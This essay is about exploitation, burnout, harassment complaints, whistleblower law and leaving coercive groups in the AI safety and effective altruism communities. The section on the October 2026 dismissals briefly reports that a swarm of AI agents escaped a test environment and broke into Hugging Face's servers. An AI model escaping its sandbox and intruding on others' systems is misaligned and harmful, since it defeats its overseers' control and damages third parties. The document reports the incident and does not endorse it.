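Counselling can still help someone who is depressed or grieving, whatever her hours, and employers should pay for it without learning who uses it. Greenberg mostly suggests changes in habits. He reads one news story a day, and advises people in AI to choose a few trusted sources and stop checking the rest, because most updates only remind them of a danger they already know about. He had a self-help book to promote at the time, and the advice rests largely on his experience, but it is free to try. It would do little for a researcher whose two managers have each given her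 a full-time job.

### After a rejection

Burnout harms people who got into the field. Many more people fail to get in, and some of them are easier to exploit as a result. If an applicant had a 5.7% chance of an offer from each of ten programmes, as at MATS, and the outcomes were independent, she would have a 56% chance (0.943^10) of being rejected by all ten. Real chances vary, but a capable applicant can easily be rejected many times, and she may conclude that she is no use to the world.

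That conclusion is especially painful for someone who believes that everything depends on AI and that other careers are therefore pointless. Almost any offer in AI safety looks better to her than nursing or accountancy. She may feel grateful to a founder who offers little pay, no contract and a mattress in the house where the team works. He may also tell her that she is special and that the big programmes were too conventional to see it. Rodriguez admitted in the interview that part of her drive came from wanting to be one of the few people who could make a difference. Most people with that wish never meet anyone who abuses it, but a manipulative leader can promise to fulfil it.

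Some applicants also weaken their position before they have an offer. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* mentions students who do the bare minimum to stay enrolled while they run a campus AI safety group, and others who drop out or leave stable careers. These choices can be sensible, but they leave applicants with fewer alternatives if their only offer is a bad one.

The evidence for this route into exploitation is limited mainly to a few people's accounts, including some of Brennan's interviews. No published study seems to have followed rejected applicants to see where they went. But the precautions take little effort and would be kind even if exploitation turned out to be rare.

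- *Hiring bodies* can give the number of applicants and places in the rejection letter, and say, if it is true, that they turned down people who could have done the job. They can add: "Please don't leave a job or a degree in order to apply again." They should pay for long work tests, keep to a decision date, and encourage someone to reapply only if they think she has a fair chance.
- *Mentors* can tell a student to keep her place at university until she has a signed offer, and can read the offer with her. They can also talk about effort as the productivity coach who wrote *You're enough* talks about donations. The coach admires people who give away half their income, but doesn't expect it and deeply respects those who give a tenth.
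- *Programmes* can give rejected finalists a short call with specific advice, including advice to do something else. They can introduce them to people who care about AI risk and have other careers, such as Blume, who works as a programmer and gives money to the cause. For those they accept, they can set aside money for a return to a previous profession.

Programmes usually count applications, fellows and job placements, so a fellow who takes a job and burns out six months later still counts as a success. They could instead call fellows and rejected finalists a year later and ask what they are doing, who pays them, where they live and whether they have friends outside the field. If a finalist says she is working unpaid for a group that also houses her, the caller can offer to go through the terms with her that week.

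## Receiving complaints, investigating them and warning others

A caller who offers to go through a finalist's terms may also hear a complaint about someone's conduct. Suppose the finalist says that the founder, who is also her landlord, has twice come into her bedroom at night, and asks the caller not to tell anyone. The caller's response will affect whether the finalist gets help, whether the founder gets a fair hearing, and whether the next recruit moves into that house without knowing what she reported.

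### Why people stay silent

Chai Feldblum and Victoria Lipnic reviewed the research for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2016 and found that roughly three in four people who experienced harassment at work never raised it with a supervisor, manager or union representative, because they expected disbelief, inaction, blame or retaliation. The Gender Equality Commission's *Spotlight on sexual harassment*, which covers workplaces in the Australian state of Victoria, adds that some people don't know how to report harassment. Others tell a manager who never writes it down.

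In AI safety, the complaint may also go to a friend of the accused. Someone who thinks the work is preventing extinction may keep quiet to protect it from scandal, as some Amnesty staff did.

Her distrust may be justified. Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" when an institution that someone depends on adds to the harm they have suffered, for instance by making it hard to report. In a 2013 study, Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd surveyed 345 female American students, 233 of whom had had an unwanted sexual experience. Of those 233, the women who also described institutional betrayal had more anxiety, dissociation and sexual difficulties than the others. The students answered all the questions in one sitting, so the most distressed women may have judged their institutions more harshly. But a recent case in effective altruism shows how an institution can add to the harm.

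The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity of about 50 staff that runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) writes that in November 2024 a colleague at CEA sent five people, including the chief executive, a document containing a sexualised account of her rape, which had happened outside work and was unrelated to CEA. The document also speculated about her mental health. At least 11 employees eventually had access to it, and she learned of it only because one of them told her in confidence.

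Nobody acted for nine months, until Fran filed a complaint herself. An outside lawyer then concluded that the document was harassment. CEA ordered Fran and her colleague not to contact each other, although they worked in the same office, and suggested measures such as designated walking paths and assigned meal times. Fran resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By then Fran had told a board member that she would write about it publicly. The colleague left, the chief executive apologised, and CEA paid Fran a settlement without asking her to stay silent.

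The chief executive has since publicly accepted that CEA made serious mistakes. He explained that the document was mainly a complaint about somebody else's behaviour, and that staff had concentrated on assessing that complaint and keeping it confidential. Other personnel departments could easily make the same mistake. A complaint can itself be an act of misconduct, and the organisation then has two cases to deal with. Fran does not think the leaders knowingly enabled harassment, and says the second investigator didn't think so either. The harm came from a dozen people who each read the document, or knew about it, and left the matter to someone else.

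### First contact and the first night

It's best for an organisation to offer a named person inside it, a named person outside it and an anonymous form for complaints. Anonymous reports are hard to follow up, so CEA's *Contact our team* page suggests leaving a throwaway email address for questions. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Our Third-Party Whistleblower Policy* lets people report a charity to Animal Charity Evaluators, an outside body that assesses charities, where only one director can read the forms. A fellowship could take reports about the small groups that hire its alumni in the same way. In medicine, RCS England's *Surgeons call for ‘national anonymous reporting’* (2026) responds to tribunal data in which 18 of 48 types of sexual misconduct allegation involved a colleague.

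Listeners often make the mistake of promising complete secrecy in the first minute. The caller might instead say, "Before you go on, I can keep this private unless somebody is in serious danger." She then lets the finalist talk without suggesting answers, and writes down the account in the finalist's own words, with the date. If the finalist wants nothing done, the caller can usually respect that and ask whether she may contact the finalist again if someone else reports the same man.

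The finalist's safety comes before any fact-finding. The caller asks where she will sleep tonight, whether anyone else in the house is at risk, and whether the founder is likely to find out that she has spoken. A week in a hotel is a small expense compared with almost any harm that could follow. She should keep her messages. If she has been assaulted, she may need medical care within hours or days. Even a conscientious listener can make the mistake of letting her go back to the house on Monday to wait for an interview on Thursday.

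She also needs to know that she can go to the police, and the choice should be hers. In February 2023 TIME published an investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism that described a case in a shared house in San Francisco. An ex-girlfriend accused a resident of sexual misconduct, the resident denied it, and the housemates brought in a mediator. A woman who took part says the mediator told them, "You should never go to the police." The mediator told the magazine that her words had been misrepresented, but confirmed that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. That may be good advice for some victims, but it is risky coming from someone who is also trying to keep a community together.

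### Who investigates

A manager is the cheapest investigator. Other options are a trained colleague from another team, a panel of volunteers, or an outside lawyer or specialist. Hiring an outsider may cost a small charity several months' salary. The most common mistake at this step is choosing someone with a tie to the accused. In a second dispute that TIME described, the same mediator was romantically involved with the accused man. She said she hadn't considered it an official mediation.

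CFAR's handling of Brent Dill, the leader of Black Lotus, is the best-documented failure of a volunteer panel. In 2017 CFAR appointed three unpaid people, one of them on its own staff, to hear disputes among its alumni. In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's brought the panel allegations of abuse. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. That September three people published online accounts of his behaviour, and CFAR banned him provisionally and disbanded the panel.

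According to CFAR's first statement, the panel had emailed a number of people about its investigation and named the accuser, who had trusted it to be discreet. The email wrongly said that the online accounts contained nothing new. It also treated the panel's answer to a narrow question, whether to ban Dill from CFAR's spaces on the evidence so far, as close to a verdict on him.

In a longer account, CFAR says that it finds the allegations credible and that its leaders should have noticed the problems with the panel's report. The report did not mention, for privacy reasons, that anyone had alleged abuse. It repeated Dill's stories about himself nearly word for word and read like a press release on his behalf. The panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners, because nobody had made sure the panel studied how to run such an investigation. Dill had also set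 out to befriend CFAR's staff, and several now feel that he manipulated them into ignoring their first reactions to him.

CFAR had warnings before any complaint arrived. In 2017 it let Dill help at a summer programme for high school students, where he invited a minor to leave early and join him at Burning Man. The student decided against it, and other staff stepped in. CFAR stopped inviting him to youth programmes but still invited him to some other events, and he came to at least two of its parties after the complaint. If staff had searched for his old writings online, they might have learned that several earlier communities had thrown him out. CFAR knows of no serious harm from his contact with its events, though many people said they met him there or trusted him more because of them.

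An outside investigator would have avoided some of this, but outsiders may be loyal to the employer that pays them. Middlesex University's *Investigating the Investigators* (2026) surveyed 126 people whom England's health service had investigated, and the vast majority were very dissatisfied with the impartiality of external investigators. One remarked that they call themselves independent but the employer pays them. People under investigation have reasons to dislike whoever investigated them, so the survey can't establish bias, but it does support some simple precautions. The board hires the investigator without input from the accused manager, and both sides can object to the choice and see the written instructions. At CEA the outside lawyer reached the first conclusion, but CEA's own legal team did the interviews, and Fran says they began telling her the colleague's point of view while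 they took her statement.

### How sure to be

A criminal court must be sure that a defendant is guilty before it convicts. Civil courts and most employers use the balance of probabilities, meaning that something is more likely than not. Some American universities require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those two. Organisations make a mistake when they demand a criminal court's certainty before withdrawing an invitation, or when they allow someone's career to be ended by a rumour.

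The right level of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly keeping a man out of a weekend retreat does 1 unit of harm and letting in a dangerous man does 9, but that wrongly dismissing a man and keeping on a dangerous one are equally harmful.

- Retreat: keep him out if the chance that he is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.
- Dismissal: dismiss him if that chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%.

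The same evidence can therefore justify one step and not the other. A director of an existential-risk organisation can easily abuse this calculation by counting the accused man's contribution to preventing extinction as a loss if he is dismissed. The director can then set the threshold of evidence as high as he likes. It's safer to fix the standard of proof in writing before anyone knows whom it will apply to, and the balance of probabilities is a sensible standard for a finding of misconduct.

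People who reason with probabilities can also calculate one that doesn't help with the decision they face. In the San Francisco house, a resident reasoned that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, so there was a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had done something horrible. The arithmetic is right for a household of about 31, but it gives the chance that anyone in the house had ever done such a thing, while the residents had to decide about one man and two women's accounts of him.

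Praise for the accused is often weaker evidence than it seems. After an inquiry into one prominent effective altruist, a colleague wrote that the man had hurt women because he couldn't read their feelings, not because he was a predator. Another commenter replied that a skilled manipulator would also have made a good impression on his male peers. A third thought that a considered view from someone who knew him still counted for something. That is fair, but an investigator learns more from people who once depended on the accused for a job, a grant or a place to live.

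### While the investigation runs

Interim measures protect people before there is a finding. The accused can work from home, take paid leave, move out of shared housing at the organisation's expense or stay away from events. CFAR said its provisional ban was not a judgement and would be appropriate for any allegation of that kind, proven or not. Organisations too often move the complainant instead, because she is junior and her absence causes less trouble. In the finalist's case, the founder holds the lease, so the finalist may prefer to leave, but the choice should be hers and someone else should pay.

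An investigation can seriously harm the person being investigated, even if they have done nothing wrong. Tom Bourne and colleagues surveyed nearly 8,000 British doctors for a 2015 study. Of those with a current or recent complaint against them, 16.9% had moderate or severe depression, compared with 9.5% of those who had never had a complaint. Only about 8% of the doctors invited completed the survey, and a doctor's depression may sometimes lead to a complaint. But Middlesex University's interviewees also described lasting damage to their health and careers, and more than one said a marriage had broken down or nearly broken down. Some believed managers had started an investigation to punish them for raising concerns.

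The accused should therefore get the allegations in writing, full pay, a contact person who isn't the investigator, and a date by which he will hear something. He needs to be free to talk to a friend, a doctor and a lawyer. Delay hurts both sides, and it is common. The Harmonised Reporting Scheme (2026), through which aid organisations pool data on sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment, describes 145 incidents reported in the six months to March 2026, of which 26% were still open, though some may have been only weeks old.

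### Decision, appeal and record

For each allegation, the decision-maker can find that the alleged conduct happened, that it didn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The third finding is useful because it doesn't imply that the complainant lied or that the accused is guilty. If misconduct happened, the options range from an apology and training, through limits on his role or a temporary ban, to dismissal and referral to the police. Organisations often announce a new policy at this stage but change little for the person who complained. Fran heard about updated policies while she was still expected to share an office with the man who had harassed her.

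Either side should have one appeal, within a few weeks, on the grounds that the process was unfair, new evidence has come up or the penalty is disproportionate. Someone who took no part in the first decision must hear it. A very small organisation can arrange with another charity for each board to hear the other's appeals. People must also be able to use the appeal. One health service clinician learned that a grievance could not go to appeal because it was still at the "first informal stage". The appeal was useful in Fran's case, where the second investigator criticised CEA for reaching its first conclusion without letting her see the document.

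Records of complaints are easy to neglect, but nobody can see a pattern without them. Suppose three junior researchers complain about the same mentor over four years, each to a different manager. If nobody recorded the complaints in one place, the third manager will treat the complaint she receives as a first offence. The record should include the date, the allegation, who decided what and why, and when somebody will review or delete it. Two people should have access, so that the record isn't lost if one of them resigns or turns out to be a friend of the accused. CFAR's staff had kept Dill out of various events one at a time, without a common policy or list of reasons.

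### The community health team

Effective altruism has a standing service for such problems, but AI safety has no exact equivalent. CEA's community health team takes complaints about people anywhere in the movement, advises local groups and funders, and helps organisers handle conflicts. CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the team does not offer therapy or restorative justice and is not CEA's own HR department.

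The team has modest powers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) says the team can talk to the subject of a complaint, keep them out of CEA's events, inform other organisations and, very rarely, warn the public. It cannot evict them from a shared house or make an AI company fire them. Julia Wise, who has done this work since 2016 and now leads the team, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations.

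The 2022 description summarizes what the team counted as 19 cases from about 2021. The team barred two people from at least one conference, and moderators removed a third from a Facebook group. Most of the other cases ended in advice, a conversation or an apology. These numbers can't show how common abuse is in effective altruism, because most victims of harassment never report it and nobody knows exactly who belongs to the movement.

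The TIME article tested the team severely. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people, including seven women who reported misconduct ranging from harassment to assault. An influential man had arranged a job interview in Britain for one woman. After flying there, she found that she was expected to stay at his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. He was on the board of the charity that then housed CEA, and Wise already knew of complaints about him. He resigned that month.

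The charity, Effective Ventures, had the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills investigate both him and the team. In 2024 its boards reported that he had repeatedly made advances to younger and less influential women, in at least one case after being asked to stop, and that this had caused substantial harm. They banned him from their activities for two years from the date he resigned and required training before he could return. He accepted the general picture and apologised, but said one of the findings confused him.

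The boards found no bad intent in the team and disciplined nobody. But Wise was a friend of the man, there was no rule for when a case had to go to the boards, and her manager had only partial information about the accusations. Wise told the full boards only after the article had described the man without naming him. She has said she wishes she had asked the women for permission to bring in a colleague, and had contacted a woman whom the man said he had made uncomfortable. The boards had the full report, but the people interviewed never saw it, so outsiders must take the summary largely on trust.

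The team also reviewed itself and changed its rules. Members now hand over cases that involve close friends, housemates, current or past partners, or anyone who has personally funded them. They consult CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside second opinion, if a complaint concerns a leader or major funder. The *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) requires them to keep what people tell them private, with exceptions for legal duties and serious danger.

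In October 2026 the team had five members, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff page. It can do good work. A woman now on CEA's conference staff has written that when she was about 21, her partner reported an incident to Wise, and she felt protected enough to stay in the movement. But the team is weakest when the complaint is about CEA. When Fran wrote to the team, it tried to step in, but managers told it to leave the matter to personnel staff. Complaints about the team itself go to Wise, then her manager, then CEA's chief executive, all of whom work for the same charity. Anyone with a grievance against CEA needs a route to its board or to someone outside.

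### Accusing someone in public

People usually go public because the private route has failed or they don't trust it. Going public sometimes works quickly. The three public accounts of Dill's behaviour got him banned within days, after CFAR's panel had spent months on the case and recommended no ban. The accounts also led others to describe what they knew. Pace's post about Nonlinear was a messier case, because he published it before seeing the founders' evidence.

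In a post from April 2026, someone accused two people connected with the rationalist community of putting others under psychological pressure until some of them broke down. According to the post, earlier reports about one of the two had led to nothing because of social or legal pressure. Someone replied that collecting such accounts can help, because bad experiences reported by five people suggest a pattern, whereas five reported by one person may mean only that two people don't get on.

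The replies also show how little such a post can settle. The post blamed the accused for deaths and for several people's psychosis, which even a coroner or psychiatrist would find hard to establish and forum readers cannot. Some readers asked for specific acts and dates. Another, who had been received badly after reporting an assault, took these questions as a sign that the people asking were not safe to talk to. One commenter thought the accused might attract people who were already in crisis, which would make the breakdowns harder to interpret. Part of the thread drifted into whether intelligence agencies use similar tactics.

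Another commenter advised readers to put every incident in a spreadsheet, estimate how strongly each one pointed to guilt, and multiply the estimates. That works only if the reports are independent. Suppose each of three reports is three times as likely if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. Multiplying them raises the odds of guilt 27-fold, but if the second and third writers are repeating the first, the odds should rise only threefold. In a community where everyone reads the same forums and goes to the same parties, an investigator has to interview the writers to find out whether their reports are independent.

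Public posts can also turn a dispute over facts into a test of loyalty. An event organiser in the thread wrote that threatening a libel suit was reason enough not to invite someone, because such threats silence legitimate criticism. Someone else was appalled that he might exclude a person without checking whether they had been libelled. Both fears are reasonable, but they don't help establish what the accused did.

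Somebody who decides to publish can reduce the risks by separating what she saw from what others told her, giving dates, and leaving out diagnoses and other people's secrets. She can also send the accused the specific claims and set a short deadline for a reply, unless that would endanger someone. A lawyer should read the draft. An organisation that finds itself described in such a post should treat the post as a complaint, whatever its tone, and start at the first step.

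### Warning the next employer

A person who leaves one organisation under suspicion of misconduct can often start afresh at another. The aid sector tries to prevent this through the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme. Before hiring, a member organisation asks the candidate's previous employers whether they found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and whether they are investigating such an allegation now. The scheme's web page, *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected*, reports that over 380 organisations use it. They have made more than 220,000 checks and rejected 677 applications, or roughly one for every 325 checks.

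The scheme's *Implementation Data* for 2019 to 2023 reports that former employers answered 87% of requests and that no complaint or lawsuit about the scheme had succeeded. The 385 rejections in those years include candidates whose former employers gave no usable answer, so 385 is not a count of abusers caught. Nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates would have harmed someone, or how many other people never applied because they expected a check.

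The method would need changes for AI safety. A mentor, volunteer or leaseholder may have no former employer to ask, and a seven-person start-up may keep no records. The two questions also cover only sexual misconduct, so a founder who isolated and exhausted his staff would pass. Fellowships and larger employers could still start with these two questions and add one about findings of bullying or coercion. They should ask the candidate's permission first, and let the candidate see and respond to the answers.

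Event bans are the other common warning, and they are often secret. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives the example of "Steve", a composite of several real cases. An ex-partner found him intimidating during an argument, and people in his former city described him as pushy. One said he had pressed to stay at their house when they wanted him to leave. None of these people would let the Centre tell him who had spoken. The Centre kept him out of its conferences and told him it couldn't explain why.

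Critics find this unfair, and one commented that courts developed due process because secret accusations do so much harm. Steve can't correct a mistake he never hears about. But if the team always named its sources, fewer people would come forward, and the next person like him would get in. A reasonable compromise is to tell him the type of behaviour and the rough period, hide details that would identify anyone, and have a second person review the file. The team should choose a milder measure when it can tell him less, and any ban should expire after a year or two unless someone renews it.

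The person who gives such warnings shouldn't also be the person people confide in. A commenter on the 2022 description quoted an email in which Wise said that funders sometimes asked for her impressions of people, and that complaints made to her might affect her answer. She added that she couldn't remember this ever happening and that she needed a clearer policy. The team now says that when people tell it unflattering things about themselves, by default it won't use that information against them, with exceptions for matters such as crime and danger.

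### Reports that wait for a second one

Many victims would speak if they knew they weren't the only one. An information escrow lets a victim deposit a report with a neutral body, which keeps it sealed until someone else names the same person. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in a 2012 law article, and the American non-profit Callisto has since offered a matching service of this kind to students.

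How well it works depends on how many victims use it. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which one man has harmed five people and each of them decides independently whether to report.

| Chance that each victim reports | At least one report | Two or more reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 47% |

For the first row, the chance of no report is 0.9^5 = 0.59 and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 0.33, which leaves 0.08 for two or more. If the escrow makes people feel safe enough to raise each person's chance of reporting from 0.1 to 0.3, the man's chance of exposure rises from 8% to 47%.

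The fairer comparison is with an ordinary complaints office that acts on a single report. If each victim has a 0.1 chance of reporting, the office would hear about the man 41% of the time. An escrow reaches that rate only if each victim's chance of reporting rises to about 0.27. An escrow is therefore a poor replacement for a complaints office that people trust, though it is a useful addition where people don't trust the office. It also does nothing for a man's first victim until there is a second. With two victims and a reporting chance of 0.3, a match happens 9% of the time.

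A service that holds reports until two of them name the same person should let depositors withdraw a report or turn it into an ordinary complaint at any time. The body that holds the reports should have no role in grants or hiring. A match should open an investigation with the same steps as any other complaint, and should never trigger a penalty by itself. In a field where forty people know each other, the accused may guess who the two depositors are as soon as an investigation opens, so the service has to warn depositors of this beforehand.

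### False accusations and collusion

Deliberately false reports happen, but they seem to be a small minority. David Lisak and colleagues examined 136 sexual assault reports made to one American university over ten years, and in 2010 they classified 8 (5.9%) as false. They counted a report as false only if an investigation had produced evidence that the assault did not happen. Many other cases never went far enough for anyone to know, so the true share could be higher. The figure also may not fit complaints about a controlling manager, which depend heavily on interpretation.

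Disputes about meaning may be more common than lies. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that the accuser and the accused typically agree on the basic events but disagree about how to interpret them. The accused can still be right. In one of the Centre's 19 cases, someone had publicly called a community member abusive. After speaking to both, the team thought that if either had behaved worse, it was the accuser.

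Requiring two reports protects innocent people well against false accusers who act separately, but poorly if the accusers work together. Suppose an innocent researcher has a 1% chance of receiving one false report.

- If a second false report is independent and equally unlikely: 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.
- If one false accuser in ten persuades a friend to join in: 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000.

Collusion would make a false match ten times as likely here, but still rare. An escrow can make collusion harder by requiring a detailed, dated account with each deposit and never telling depositors how many reports it holds on someone. Investigators can then interview the two depositors separately, ask how they know each other, and check their accounts against messages and travel records.

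Housemates who have had the same frightening experience will naturally talk about it, and each may then remember it partly in the other's words, so contact between accusers isn't proof of collusion. An investigator who treated it as proof would have to throw out most complaints from shared houses. If an allegation fails for lack of evidence, the person who made it should face no penalty. An organisation should discipline a complainant only when it can show, to the same standard of proof it applies to everyone else, that she knew what she said was untrue.

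## Making it possible to speak out and to leave

Confidentiality agreements often give people the impression that they have promised never to use a complaints procedure, which makes the procedure useless to them. Some agreements do forbid almost any criticism. Confidentiality agreements also make it harder to leave, because someone who can't describe what happened to her can't easily explain to friends why she needs a room, or to a new employer why she left her last job.

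### Secrets that protect people and secrets that protect a leader

Some technical details in AI safety have to stay secret, but a rule broad enough to cover everything dangerous usually covers the director's temper too. Four questions help to tell a sound rule from one that protects a leader:

- *What does it cover?* A sound rule names the technical details, such as the method used in one project. A rule about "anything concerning the organisation" is too broad.
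- *Who decided?* Somebody other than the person whom disclosure would embarrass should approve the rule and write down the reason.
- *When does it lapse?* It should end on a date, or after an event such as the developer fixing the flaw.
- *Whom can staff always tell?* They should never need permission to talk to a doctor, lawyer, regulator or relative about their own hours, health, housing, pay and treatment.

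The last question matters most to someone in trouble. A researcher can tell her sister that she hasn't had a day off since August without disclosing dangerous details of her work on pathogens.

Leverage Research and its critics disagree about how its secrecy rules would do on this test. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* claims that members could publish almost nothing. A Leverage spokesperson disputed this, saying that from 2012 to 2016 members needed permission only to put long pieces online, and that an approval team agreed to most requests. In 2016 Leverage gave blanket permission for long pieces unrelated to its work. Its director could not recall any ordinary personal writing being refused, though the spokesperson conceded that the policy had made some normal conversations with outsiders harder than intended. Both accounts could be accurate, because members who had heard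 about the colleague reprimanded over a blog might never have asked for permission, and a count of approvals leaves out requests that were never made.

The confusion over how many people had signed Leverage's 2019 exit agreement also mattered, because someone who thinks she is the only one holding out is under much more pressure than someone who knows that nearly half her colleagues have refused. In 2021 a reader asked Leverage to release people from their agreements or at least publish the wording. Another commenter would have minded the agreement much less if it forbade praise as well as criticism. A ban on both would still favour the organisation, because recruits usually assume that a workplace is safe until they hear otherwise.

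### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had been asked to make this promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI*, a blog post about that spring's departures, puts it at 85% of his family's net worth.

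Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature suggests he knew about the terms, but it doesn't prove he read the documents closely. OpenAI never used the power, but that matters little, because an employee deciding whether to speak can't know that it never will.

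In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The second request is harder to grant because an employee may misjudge what is dangerous, and publication can't be undone. A company that refuses it should at least let staff take concerns that involve confidential information to an outside body that can keep it secret.

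### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

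OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

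The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons they say they were given. Korbak says the company told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says it accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and that the IT staff never removed it, though she had asked them to. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers said OpenAI's handling of the firings was making colleagues "afraid to speak".

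The public evidence doesn't settle this. Leakers use disappearing messages, but so do many people who merely like privacy. OpenAI may have punished the researchers for working with outsiders, but that work also gave them more chances to break a rule by accident. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not published specifics. Twenty Democratic members of Congress asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

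OpenAI's remaining staff have to guess what they may share with outside evaluators, and a cautious person will avoid evaluators altogether. An organisation can prevent some of this by giving staff a written list of what each evaluator may see. If it still dismisses someone over a leak, it can put the reasons in writing and let somebody outside management review them.

### What whistleblower law covers

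California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, puts the threshold for a catastrophe at danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

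Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that they must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to directors. These are good rules for any organisation, since complaints often go unresolved because nobody has to say what happened to them.

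Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments to the act narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may not be protected. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or to an evaluator such as METR. And it doesn't protect a fellow who reports that her mentor wants her to stop seeing her family, because that harm doesn't meet the act's threshold of endangering 50 lives.

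For ordinary mistreatment, California's general whistleblower law is more useful. It covers employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Since 2022 the state has also banned exit agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment. But much of what coercive groups do is legal, such as a founder persuading an adult to give up her friends. Volunteers and unpaid trainees also often don't count as employees.

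Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. People thinking of reporting should therefore see their own lawyer first and keep a dated record of what they raised and when. They should not copy confidential files to a personal account, because that could give their employer a genuine reason to dismiss them.

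### How people leave, and how they fare

Most people who leave demanding groups leave on their own, and fairly soon. Saul Levine, a psychiatrist who studied hundreds of young members of intense groups for *Radical Departures* (1984), found that more than nine in ten went home within two years. Groups in which people stay for ten years may be different.

Leaving usually takes a while. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had given up an important role, including nuns, doctors and divorced parents. They typically began with doubts and then looked quietly at alternatives. Some event, often a small one, made them decide, and afterwards they had to work out who they were without the role. Outsiders can help most while someone is looking at alternatives, because a researcher who can't picture another job or home may go back to suppressing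 her doubts.

For *Leaving Cults* (1987), Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church or one of two similar religious movements without outside intervention, and 45 who were still members. Those who had left described renewed contact with the outside world, a close relationship the group could not control, leaders who broke their own rules, and disappointment at how little the group was changing the world. Such disappointment could easily arise in a project that promised to prevent extinction.

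Of the 45 former members Wright studied, about 42% left in secret, 47% told others first and left quietly, and 11% made a public declaration. When asked how they now felt, 67% said they were wiser for the experience and only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed. These results are much more positive than those of the psychological abuse studies, which drew on networks of former members. Wright's sample was small and limited to people who had left without help, so neither set of results gives a complete picture.

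Christopher Scheitle and Amy Adamczyk (2010) used a better sample, the General Social Survey, which interviews a random selection of American adults. People who had grown up in strict groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses and left were more likely to report poor health than people who had left other religions. Those who stayed in the strict groups reported good health. Losing family and friends could well explain this, but poor health may also make a strict group harder to stay in. Most AI safety recruits join as adults and have an earlier life to return to, which should make leaving easier for them.

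Researchers have begun to study the doubts that people post online. In 2021 Shruti Phadke, Mattia Samory and Tanushree Mitra analysed 1.2 million posts and comments from 12 Reddit forums about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Users who expressed doubts later posted less and were more likely to leave. These posts have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them at the time instead of reconstructing their reasons years later. But a user who stops posting may still believe the theory, and users can leave a forum without giving anything up.

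### What friends and relatives can do

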